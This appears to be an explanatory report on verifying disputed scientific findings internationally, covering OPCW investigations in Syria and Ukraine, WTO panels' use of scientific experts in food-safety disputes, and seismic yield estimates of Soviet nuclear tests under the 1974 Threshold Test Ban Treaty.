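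Analysts and diplomats have suggested several other reasons why no state has requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may fear that the inspectors will find nothing. The accused state has about five days between learning of the request and having to admit them, which may be enough to clean out a small laboratory, and a clean report would then help a guilty state. The request may also reveal how the accuser gets its intelligence, or provoke a demand to inspect one of its own sites. States can instead use quieter methods, including informal talks and visits by invitation. Some governments see the absence of requests as a success and think the threat of inspection deters cheating.

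The case of Sudan suggests that deterrence is not the whole explanation. In July 2026 the United States said its own technical analysis had established the use of chemical weapons, and it wanted inspectors sent immediately. The Convention would have let it demand an inspection without Sudan's consent, but it pressed Sudan to invite inspectors instead. A civil war is dangerous for inspectors, and samples from attacks in 2024 might no longer show much. But demanding an inspection would also have required the United States to submit the information behind its accusation.

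### Douma and the problem of chlorine

In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. As the International Peace Institute (2017) explains, an investigation under Article IX could have determined whether a state had used chemical weapons, but no state had requested one.

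The mission's most disputed case was an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Dozens of people died. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the attack. A week after it, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. The inspectors reached the location two weeks after the attack and found two yellow gas cylinders, one on a rooftop balcony and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling.

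The designated laboratories found no trace of nerve agents, which counted against early suggestions that the attackers had used them. In its final report of March 2019, the mission said there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

A chlorine attack is much harder to prove than a Novichok attack. The gas disperses quickly and reacts with wood, dust and concrete, leaving chlorinated compounds, some of which can also come from household bleach or treated water. Two laboratories may agree on which compounds are in a piece of wood while investigators still disagree about how they got there. The mission therefore also relied on witnesses, medical evidence, and engineering studies of the cylinders and the damage.

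Some of the dissent came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an inspector and engineer, was leaked. He had concluded that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector had complained by email in June 2018 that managers' edits had made a draft report misleading, partly because it no longer made clear how low the levels of some chlorinated compounds were. The two men objected to what their colleagues had inferred from the chemical analysis and to how managers had treated those who disagreed, but the analysis itself was not in dispute.

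In February 2020, the OPCW published the inquiry it had commissioned into the leaks. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said one inspector had never been a member of the mission and had played only a minor supporting role. The other had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias stood by the mission's report and said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

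Their limited roles were relevant, because an engineer who has not seen later calculations may well reach a different conclusion. But pointing this out did not answer Henderson's argument about the cylinders. Openly comparing his assessment with the calculations of the mission's outside experts would have been more useful. The OPCW came closer to doing this in January 2023, when another of its teams published a detailed report on Douma. That team considered and rejected the possibility that someone had staged the scene. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified.

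### How the OPCW gained the power to name perpetrators

That later report was possible only because the member states had given the OPCW's staff a new task, identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations had investigated this from 2015, but its mandate ended in late 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension in the UN Security Council. Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no government has a veto.

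In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted to let the staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Opponents, including Russia, argued that the Convention did not give the staff this role and that the decision would divide the organisation along political lines. The vote did split along those lines, but the Convention gives the Conference broad authority to oversee its implementation.

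| Date | Body | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2018 | Executive Council | Support a joint inquiry into Salisbury | 6 | 15 |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference | Let the staff name perpetrators in Syria | 82 | 24 |
| 9 July 2020 | Executive Council | Demand that Syria declare its remaining weapons | 29 | 3 |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 |

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against in the council, but the Conference counts only votes for and against. The 34 states that abstained on suspending Syria therefore made the suspension easier to pass.

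The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Laboratory evidence was more helpful here than at Douma because the OPCW had samples from the stocks Syria had given up, and impurities in the sarin matched Syria's method of production. A chemical finding can support a conclusion about who was responsible only if investigators have a reference sample to compare it with.

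In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not comply, and the Conference suspended its right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the organisation. This was the first such penalty in the OPCW's history, and it came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Russia, China and Iran were among the 15 states that voted against the suspension.

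### What emerged after Assad fell

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria denied using chemical weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government let the inspectors in. In October 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council referred to more than 11 years of obstruction by the former government and arranged for faster destruction of whatever the inspectors found (*Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

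Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations when it joined the OPCW in 2013. WTOP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW suspects about 100 more sites. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August they confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In November they found what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons. Syria's emergencies minister said his government had also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

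The earlier inspections did verify the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to a monthly report by the OPCW (2026). Staff could do this because they knew where to look. Confirming that a declaration is complete is much harder, and for years they could only report gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's.

The discoveries show that Assad's government lied about its stockpile, which makes its other denials less credible, but they do not prove who dropped the cylinders at Douma. More direct evidence has come from three medical workers who treated patients there. After the change of government, they said Assad's officials had pressured them into giving investigators false testimony. The new documents may eventually provide stronger evidence, such as flight orders.

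On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. The decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The suspension was supposed to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had done everything the council had demanded in 2020, but L'Orient Today reports that the members instead cited a "significant change in circumstances". The work was clearly unfinished, since they approved plans the same day to destroy more of the old stockpile. The members were rewarding a government they trusted more than the last one, which is reasonable politics but not the condition they had set.

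### Tear gas in Ukraine

Police may use CS, a common tear gas, but the Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping CS grenades to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals.

On 20 September 2024 a drone dropped a grenade into a trench near the village of Illinka. Ukraine collected the grenade's shell and two soil samples, and asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team went to Ukraine, took over the samples, interviewed witnesses and examined the records of who had handled the evidence. Ukrinform's *OPCW finds traces of toxic chemical in Russian grenade fragments* reports that the Director-General chose two designated laboratories, and that observers were present when OPCW staff prepared the samples. Both laboratories found CS in the grenade and in soil from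 beside it. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) notes that the OPCW did not try to identify where the chemical came from.

Ukraine then sent samples from three more incidents in October 2024, and the laboratories again found CS (OPCW, 2025). The findings were reliable evidence of what the samples contained, but weaker evidence of what had happened in the trenches, because one side in the war had collected the samples. The team could check the paperwork, photographs and witnesses' accounts, but it had not seen the collection itself.

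Responsibility remained an open question for two years because the staff's power to name perpetrators, granted by the Conference in 2018, applied to Syria. Elsewhere the staff could help a state investigating an attack on its own territory, and Ukraine used this option. Its 79-page report of November 2026 blamed Russian forces for the Illinka attack. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, describes one piece of evidence, a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that the investigators say shows the grenade falling. Ukraine also traced the type of grenade to a Russian state factory, then through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* (2026).

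Russia's envoy attacked the weakest part of this evidence, claiming that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). A new soil analysis would not answer this claim. Specialists could examine the video, but designated laboratories only test chemicals.

Governments also described the OPCW's role in different ways. According to Vivdych's headline, the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said that the OPCW had confirmed the report's methodology, then immediately gave its conclusion that Russia was violating the Convention. The OPCW had not reached that conclusion itself, although good handling of evidence makes a conclusion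 more credible. Britain seems to have recognised the difference, since it then called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports the same request from 34 countries and the European Union.

Russia has also cited OPCW accreditation to support its own accusations. TASS quotes a Russian claim that an OPCW-accredited defence ministry laboratory had confirmed Ukraine's use of chemical weapons, and that the OPCW had not responded to the evidence. The laboratory may be excellent, since Russian laboratories have good test results, but passing a proficiency test shows only that a laboratory can analyse a sample correctly. It does not make the laboratory's results for its own government OPCW findings, which require laboratories chosen by the Director-General and control samples whose contents those laboratories do not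 know.

### Findings and compliance judgements

The OPCW settles contested findings well when the question is whether a distinctive manufactured chemical is in a sample. No government has produced a credible rival analysis of the Salisbury samples or the Illinka grenade. The accused state did not accept the accusation in either case, but it argued about other questions instead, such as who had made the poison or whether a video was genuine. Other governments could then set the chemistry aside and concentrate on those questions. The system does less well with common chemicals such as chlorine, and it has no good public procedure for handling disagreement among its own experts.

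The OPCW's record on judging compliance is much weaker. Britain has accused Russia of breaking the Convention in Salisbury and Ukraine, but the OPCW's member states have never formally decided that it did. Russia has faced political consequences, failing to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023. But an election is an imprecise way to judge compliance, because governments can vote against a candidate for any reason without explaining why.

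Syria is the only case in which the members used laboratory results to impose a penalty, which was a suspension. They could do so because a two-thirds majority was enough to outvote Syria and its allies, which would not have been possible in New START's commission or the UN Security Council. The suspension did not persuade Assad's government to reveal its hidden weapons. Inspectors found the bombs and rockets more than five years after the suspension began, with the help of a later government.

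## How do WTO panels use scientific experts?

At the WTO, a panel decides whether a government has broken the rules, whereas at the OPCW, governments voted on that question in Syria's case. A panel normally has three members, who do not come from the disputing countries unless both sides agree, according to a British minister (Hansard, 1999). The losing government cannot outvote the panel, and until December 2019 it could not stop a ruling from taking effect.

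Most WTO disputes that need scientific experts arise under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and contaminants. A government may choose how much risk to accept, but it needs a scientific assessment of the risk to justify a restriction. Panels therefore usually rule on whether a government's assessment is good enough to justify keeping out another country's goods, and seldom on what was in a sample.

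### From a closed border to a panel

On 20 February 2020 Panama banned strawberries from Costa Rica, saying two shipments contained too much of the pesticide oxamyl. WTO's *Panama* (2021), Costa Rica's request for a panel, gives Costa Rica's side of what followed. Costa Rican inspectors visited the grower, tested for residues and found no oxamyl. Costa Rica asked for Panama's test results and sampling methods, but Panama's reply left out the results and reported other pesticides instead. Costa Rica also said that the decree Panama cited set no oxamyl limit for strawberries.

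The two governments were therefore arguing about the finding, the method and the rule at once. The visit to the grower could not settle the argument about the finding, because it took place after the shipments had left.

A government with a complaint must first ask the other government for talks. If these fail within 60 days, it can request a panel, as a University of Oslo guide to WTO terms explains. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat. According to the Cato Institute (2019), the accused government can block the request at the first meeting but not at the second. The two sides then have 20 days to agree on the panel's members, after which either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them within 10 days.

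Panel members are mostly trade diplomats, lawyers and economists. Walsh (2008) argues that they cannot properly handle scientific disputes, even with help from outside experts. One remedy would be to put scientists on the panel. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn opposes this because a scientist might have too much control over the other members, according to *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Marceau and Hawkins, 2012). Using outside experts also lets the parties read and challenge the scientific advice, which they could not do if a panel member gave it to the others in private.

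### The right to ask

Two provisions allow panels to consult experts. Article 13 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's rulebook for disputes, lets any panel seek information and technical advice from any person or body it chooses. Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement goes further, stating that a panel facing scientific or technical issues "should seek advice from experts chosen by the panel in consultation with the parties". Marceau and Hawkins read this as an obligation. They found that by 2012 panels had appointed experts in every SPS dispute except one, about Chinese poultry.

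Article 13 also lets a panel set up an expert review group, which would write a joint report. Officials of the disputing governments could not serve on it, and their citizens could do so only in limited circumstances. The WTO's index of its case law records that no panel had set up such a group by August 2022. Panels have preferred to question experts individually, partly to hear a range of opinions. A joint report might not show that one of the experts who signed it had doubts.

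Governments must answer a panel's requests for information, and a panel may take a refusal into account when deciding the facts. This matters in a dispute like the one over strawberries, where one side holds the laboratory records and the other has asked for them without success.

The parties may disagree about whether a case needs scientists. In 2015 Costa Rica restricted fresh avocados from Mexico to keep out avocado sunblotch viroid, an infectious agent that damages avocado trees. It feared that people would plant the seeds of imported fruit. Mexico replied that more than 687 million seeds had entered Costa Rica in over 20 years without a reported case of the disease in the imported fruit. Mexico did not object to consulting experts, but Costa Rica said the dispute was of a "highly legal nature". The panel decided to consult experts because its members lacked the scientific knowledge.

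### Choosing the experts

Under the avocado panel's rules, printed in WTO's *Costa Rica* (2022), the panel may ask international organisations and the parties for names of possible experts. For food, the usual organisation is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. Separate bodies cover animal health and plant pests. The parties may not contact any of these candidates about the dispute.

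Each candidate then submits a CV and a declaration of interests. In the avocado case, this had to cover:

- investments, business interests and property
- past and present clients, and involvement in similar legal cases
- active membership of groups with an agenda relevant to the dispute
- published or public opinions on the issues
- pressure or benefits that might come through an employer or family

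The parties can comment on the proposed experts and raise "compelling objections". The panel makes the final choice and can appoint someone over an objection, but it must not choose anyone it considers to have a conflict of interest. No rule sets the number of experts, though Pauwelyn has suggested three for each scientific field. Individual experts give their own views, while the staff of an international organisation speak for the organisation.

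Leading scientists have usually published their opinions, so one of the parties will have a reason to object to them. Pauwelyn warned that panels may be left with people who have never taken a position and who are normally not the best experts. The problem is worse in small fields, where a few objections and refusals can leave no one on the list.

### Written questions and a joint hearing

The panel writes the questions for the experts after inviting each party to suggest a few. The experts answer in writing, and only on subjects they know well. They can see the parties' evidence and ask for more facts through the panel. The parties then comment on the answers.

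The panel can then meet with the experts and the parties together. By then each expert has read the other experts' answers and the parties' comments. The experts make opening statements, take questions from the parties and the panel, and can question one another if the panel allows it. They can also make closing statements. The experts and the parties check the transcript of their remarks before it becomes final.

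Scientists in both the minority and the majority have to defend their opinions in front of both governments, which is better than anything the OPCW offered when its staff disagreed about the gas cylinders at Douma. But outsiders may see little of this. The avocado panel met in closed session, and its rules kept the transcript out of the published report. The panel in an earlier dispute, over trade sanctions linked to hormones in beef, had opened its hearings to the public. Pauwelyn (2009), in *The Formation Process of WTO (Soft) Norms*, treats those open hearings as an example of informal standards that developed without a change to the treaty.

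The panel is free to accept or reject the scientists' advice, but Marceau and Hawkins cite research by Michelle Grando, who found that panels usually give great weight to the experts they appoint.

### How often, and how long it takes

Pauwelyn (2002), in *The Use of Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement*, counted six panels that appointed scientific experts between 1995 and 2001. Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, only one panel had asked for expert advice. Marceau and Hawkins counted at least 13 WTO disputes with scientific experts by May 2012, though several were joint complaints about the same measure. By then, 438 complaints had been filed and 206 had reached a panel. Later panels have consulted scientists on Indian restrictions against bird flu, Korean restrictions on Japanese food, and restrictions on Mexican avocados.

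Scientific evidence slows these cases down. A panel should normally finish its report within six months of its members' appointment, and the report should be published no more than nine months after the decision to establish the panel.

| Dispute | Panel established | Panel report | Months | Appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones in beef, United States v. European Communities | May 1996 | August 1997 | 15 | January 1998 |
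| Fruit fumigation, United States v. Japan | November 1997 | October 1998 | 11 | February 1999 |
| Sanctions over hormones, European Communities v. United States and Canada | February 2005 | March 2008 | 37 | October 2008 |
| Radioactivity in food, Japan v. Korea | September 2015 | February 2018 | 29 | April 2019 |
| Avocados, Mexico v. Costa Rica | December 2018 | April 2022 | 40 | None |

None of these panels met the nine-month limit. Consulting experts was one cause of delay, and the pandemic also disrupted the avocado case, which began with Mexico's request for talks in March 2017 (WTO, 2022). Choosing scientists, waiting for their written answers and letting both sides comment would take up much of a nine-month schedule even if everyone cooperated.

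The most recent of these food and plant rulings is in the strawberry case. The panel ruled largely for Costa Rica on 5 December 2024, more than three years after it was requested. Its report, WTO's *Panama*, includes a section on consultations with experts.

### Where expert advice has to stop

Japan required exporters of certain fruits, such as apples and cherries, to prove separately for each variety that fumigation killed the codling moth. The United States complained that this was unnecessary. The panel's experts suggested a simpler check based on how much of the fumigant a new variety absorbs. If it absorbed about as much as an approved variety, the existing treatment should work. The panel ruled against Japan partly because this alternative was available.

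In 1999 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, reversed that part of the ruling in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* because the United States, the complaining party, had never proposed the alternative. The panel had used its experts to supply the argument instead. A panel may use experts to help it understand the evidence and arguments that the parties present, but not to make a party's case for it.

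The drawback of this rule is that the experts may have been right about the fruit. Without it, though, a government could lose a case to an argument it never had a proper chance to answer. The United States won the dispute anyway, because Japan did not have enough scientific evidence to justify testing by variety.

Experts also cannot decide legal questions for the panel. In a case about Australia's restrictions on New Zealand apples, the panel asked its experts whether accepting only mature apples with no symptoms of disease would achieve the level of protection Australia had chosen. The Appellate Body said that experts could estimate the risk from such apples, but that the panel had to decide whether the risk was low enough, because the answer would determine whether Australia had broken the agreement.

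### Reviewing an assessment without redoing it

The standard of review determines how closely an adjudicator may re-examine a party's scientific assessment. A panel that accepted every assessment would let governments disguise protectionism as science, but one that redid the science would replace a national food agency's judgement with that of three people who may have no scientific training.

In the long dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body chose a position between the two. The European Communities, now the European Union, had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained and won. According to WTO's *United States* (2008), the appeal report in the later stage of the dispute, they won because the studies behind the ban showed "the existence of a general risk of cancer" but did not examine the risk from residues in meat.

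George Lucier, one of the experts in the first case, had estimated that risk. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body did not consider this estimate enough to support the ban, because it did not come from a study of hormone residues in meat.

Europe commissioned more research and in 2003 adopted a new law that banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally. Europe then argued that the United States and Canada should lift the trade sanctions they had imposed after the first case. They refused, and Europe brought the complaint known as *US/Canada – Continued Suspension*.

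In 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that a panel should not ask whether a government's risk assessment is correct. It should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support it. The panel has to work through four steps:

1. Identify the science on which the government based its measure. This need not be the majority opinion among scientists.
2. Check that the science comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the scientific community's standards of rigour.
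3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment justify the measure.

The panel had gone further than this by comparing the experts' opinions and relying on whether most of them, or the most thorough, agreed with Europe's conclusions. A careful minority study would almost always fail that test. Under the Appellate Body's standard, a panel can still ask scientists whether a study's methods are sound, but it should not ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

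The avocado case shows that a government can still lose under this more deferential standard. The panel examined the studies Costa Rica relied on and did not accept some as legitimate science. The WTO lists breaches of five provisions of the SPS Agreement, including the requirements to base restrictions on a risk assessment and on sufficient scientific evidence. Costa Rica said it accepted the decision, according to Reuters' *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*.

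The standard works for an assessment because two competent agencies can reasonably disagree about what the same evidence shows. It is much less suited to a simple finding, since a laboratory that reports 212 milligrams of salt when the bottle holds 190 is wrong even if its methods are respectable.

### Experts who had to judge criticism of their own work

The Appellate Body also criticized the choice of two experts in *Continued Suspension*. Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis had worked on evaluations of the hormones by JECFA, a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies. JECFA had concluded that residues in meat were safe if farmers used the hormones properly. Europe rejected that conclusion in its risk assessments, and the panel asked Boisseau and Boobis, among others, to evaluate those assessments.

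Europe objected to both men before the panel appointed them. The panel replied that excluding everyone who had worked with JECFA would deprive it of some of the people who knew the subject best. This concern was practical, since few scientists study hormone residues in beef. But the panel was in effect asking the two men to judge a critique of their own work.

The Appellate Body ruled that the two experts' involvement was likely to raise justifiable doubts about their independence. By consulting them, the panel had denied Europe due process and compromised its own impartiality. The Appellate Body did not need to find that either man had given dishonest advice.

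The panel also consulted JECFA as an institution. When JECFA explains its own evaluation, everyone knows whose position they are hearing, but the same explanation from an expert who is supposed to be independent looks like outside confirmation.

The remedy was less clear than the rule. Marceau and Hawkins note that the Appellate Body did not automatically discard every finding that followed from the two men's advice, and that it acknowledged their testimony was hard to separate from the rest of the panel's reasoning. It reversed the panel's main conclusions about the European bans, partly because the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, but it could not complete the scientific analysis itself. More than three and a half years after the panel was set up, nobody had decided whether Europe's new assessments were good enough, and the Appellate Body told the parties to start new proceedings.

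### Caesium in Japanese food

The WTO dispute most like a disagreement over a measurement arose from the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant. Korea soon restricted some Japanese food, and in September 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and expanded its testing rules. If a Japanese product contained even a trace of caesium or iodine, the exporter had to have it tested for other radioactive substances, such as strontium and plutonium.

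Japan said that Korea could protect its consumers just as well by testing for caesium alone and rejecting anything above 100 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram. Japan argued that if caesium was below this limit, the other radioactive substances would be low enough too.

Korea's stated aim had three parts. It wanted to keep radioactivity in food at the levels found in an ordinary environment, to keep it "as low as reasonably achievable", and to keep each consumer's dose below 1 millisievert a year. Only the last part was a number, and it is possible to estimate how much food a person would have to eat to exceed it. The usual conversion factor for an adult who swallows caesium-137 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ sieverts per becquerel:

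0.001 Sv ÷ (1.3 × 10⁻⁸ Sv/Bq) ≈ 77,000 Bq

A person would reach that dose by eating about 770 kilograms of food in a year, or more than 2 kilograms a day, if all of it were at the limit of 100 becquerels per kilogram. The calculation leaves out other radioactive substances, but it shows why Japan could meet the numerical part of Korea's aim relatively easily.

The panel consulted experts and reviewed data on contamination in food from Japan and elsewhere. In February 2018 it found that Japan's alternative would keep consumers below 1 millisievert, so Korea's measures had become more restrictive than necessary. It also found that the measures discriminated against Japan, because food from Japan and from other countries had a similar potential to contain caesium below the limit.

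The Appellate Body reversed both findings in April 2019. On the first, it said the panel had treated the 1 millisievert dose limit as Korea's only aim, when an alternative measure that met the limit might still allow more radioactivity than was reasonably achievable. On discrimination, it said the panel had relied too much on measured levels in food and had not properly considered conditions in the food's place of origin that could affect future contamination.

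Korea kept its restrictions. The Appellate Body found that the panel had used the caesium readings to answer too narrow a question, not that the readings were wrong or the food unsafe. More samples would not have helped Japan show that the levels were "as low as reasonably achievable", because somebody must first decide what is reasonable.

### Adoption and retaliation

A panel's report becomes binding on the parties when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption is now almost automatic, because members can stop it only by a consensus that includes the winning party. Under the earlier trade system, adoption required a consensus in favour, so the losing party could block it.

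The losing government must then bring its measure into line with the agreement, usually within an agreed period. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising duties on the loser's exports. Here too, the members can refuse only by consensus. If the two sides disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it to match the trade the winner has lost. The amount includes no fine because the aim is to restore the balance between the two countries.

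The first Hormones case went through all these steps. Europe lost the appeal in January 1998 and did not lift its ban by the deadline in May 1999. In July the arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by up to $116.8 million a year and Canada by up to 11.3 million Canadian dollars. Both imposed 100% duties on selected European products. The American list included Roquefort cheese and truffles, whose producers had nothing to do with the ban.

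The duties did not persuade Europe to accept the meat. In 2009 Europe and the United States agreed that Europe would open a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States would reduce its sanctions. The United States ended the sanctions in 2011, and the quota later grew to 45,000 tonnes a year. Canada reached a similar agreement. Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, but North American ranchers who did not use the hormones could sell more meat there.

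Retaliation therefore made the ban costly but did not end it. Its effect also depends on the size of the winning country's economy, because a small country that raises duties on a large country's goods may hurt its own consumers more than the large country's exporters.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body should have seven members, and three must hear each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments for several years, complaining that the body exceeded its authority and missed its 90-day deadline. The appeal in the Korean food case, for example, took a year. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear new appeals. The last member left in November 2020.

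Panels still operate, but their reports no longer take effect almost automatically. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and appeals now stay pending because nobody can hear them. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing, which restores much of the veto that the WTO was designed to remove.

Panama appealed the ruling on Costa Rican food. In its notice of appeal of 24 January 2025 (WTO, *Panama*, 2025), it acknowledged that the Appellate Body had no members to hear the case and said it would await further instructions. The appeal covered the findings on strawberries, bananas and plantains, and dairy and meat. Panama did not challenge the findings on pineapples, but those are also on hold because they are in the same report.

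Panama had defended the strawberry ban as a provisional measure, which the SPS Agreement allows when scientific evidence is insufficient. Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules Dispute Panel Says* (2024) reports that the panel rejected this defence because Panama had enough information to assess the risk from oxamyl. According to Panama's notice of appeal, the panel instead rejected it because the ban was not based on the relevant information available, including two Codex guidelines. The notice is probably the more reliable account of the panel's reasoning, since it cites the paragraphs it challenges. Either way, the appeal concerns the legal test for a provisional ban and would not settle what was in the two shipments, which a second laboratory would be better suited to determine.

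A group of WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in 2020 as a substitute for the Appellate Body. It uses a WTO rule that lets two governments agree to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear an appeal and should decide it within 90 days. Their award is binding without a vote to adopt it. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe.

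By mid-2025 Malaysia and Britain had joined the MPIA, which then covered 57 WTO members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 member states. The United States and India had not joined. In 2026 the MPIA still binds only governments that have joined, and the Appellate Body still has no members.

The two Costa Rican cases show the effect of that choice. Mexico and Costa Rica had both joined the MPIA and agreed to use it for any appeal in the avocado dispute. Neither appealed, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the report on 31 May 2022, according to the WTO. Panama had not joined, so Costa Rica could not take Panama to arbitration without its consent. The US Trade Representative's *Measures concerning the importation of certain products from Costa Rica* lists that case as pending. Q Costa Rica reports that the two governments put the dispute on the agenda when Panama's president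 visited San José.

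## When has measuring again settled a dispute?

A second laboratory could have settled the argument over oxamyl in Costa Rica's strawberries if someone had kept part of the original samples and both governments had agreed to accept its result. Food inspectors and metal traders routinely make such arrangements. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, after more than ten years of argument about the power of Soviet nuclear tests.

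### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his secretary of state raised the figure overnight because the defense secretary would not go below 150.

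The limit took effect at the end of March 1976. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they were complying with it. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

The US Air Force soon began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Seismic stations around the world had recorded the explosions clearly, so the dispute was about how to estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic signal.

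### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends compressional waves, or P waves, through the Earth. A distant station measures the amplitude A of the wave and its period T, which is the duration of one cycle, and calculates a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + C

C corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. Seismologists average the results from many stations, then convert the average to a yield Y, in kilotons, using a formula fitted to past explosions whose yields they know:

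m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The values of a and b depend on the test site. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote one published formula for Nevada, where the United States tested, and another for the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For an explosion of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons. The Kazakh formula gives (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons. The same signal would mean a yield more than three times the limit in Nevada but only slightly above it in Kazakhstan.

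The difference comes from the rock. Nevada lies in a geologically active region, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock under Kazakhstan is more stable and lets them through more easily. American seismologists had evidence of this effect long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

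Even the right formula gives only an estimate. A second pair of formulas, quoted by the US National Academies, gives about 390 kilotons for Nevada and 140 for Kazakhstan at the same magnitude of 6.1. Two seismologists who agreed about the rock but used different formulas could therefore put the same Soviet test on opposite sides of the limit.

### A correction that was too small

The United States had no Soviet tests of known yield from which to derive a formula for Kazakhstan, so it used one based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Because the rock in both places absorbs P waves, analysts had to subtract a correction from a Soviet test's magnitude before applying the formula. The Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted the need for a correction in 1977, but the government chose one of only 0.2. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that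 the right value for Kazakhstan was about 0.45.

The choice makes a large difference. These are the yields that the Nevada formula above gives for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1:

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 140 kilotons |

The panel had deliberately recommended a low value so that the United States would not underestimate Soviet tests. That is a sensible precaution for planning defences but a poor basis for an accusation, because it makes a test near the limit look like a violation.

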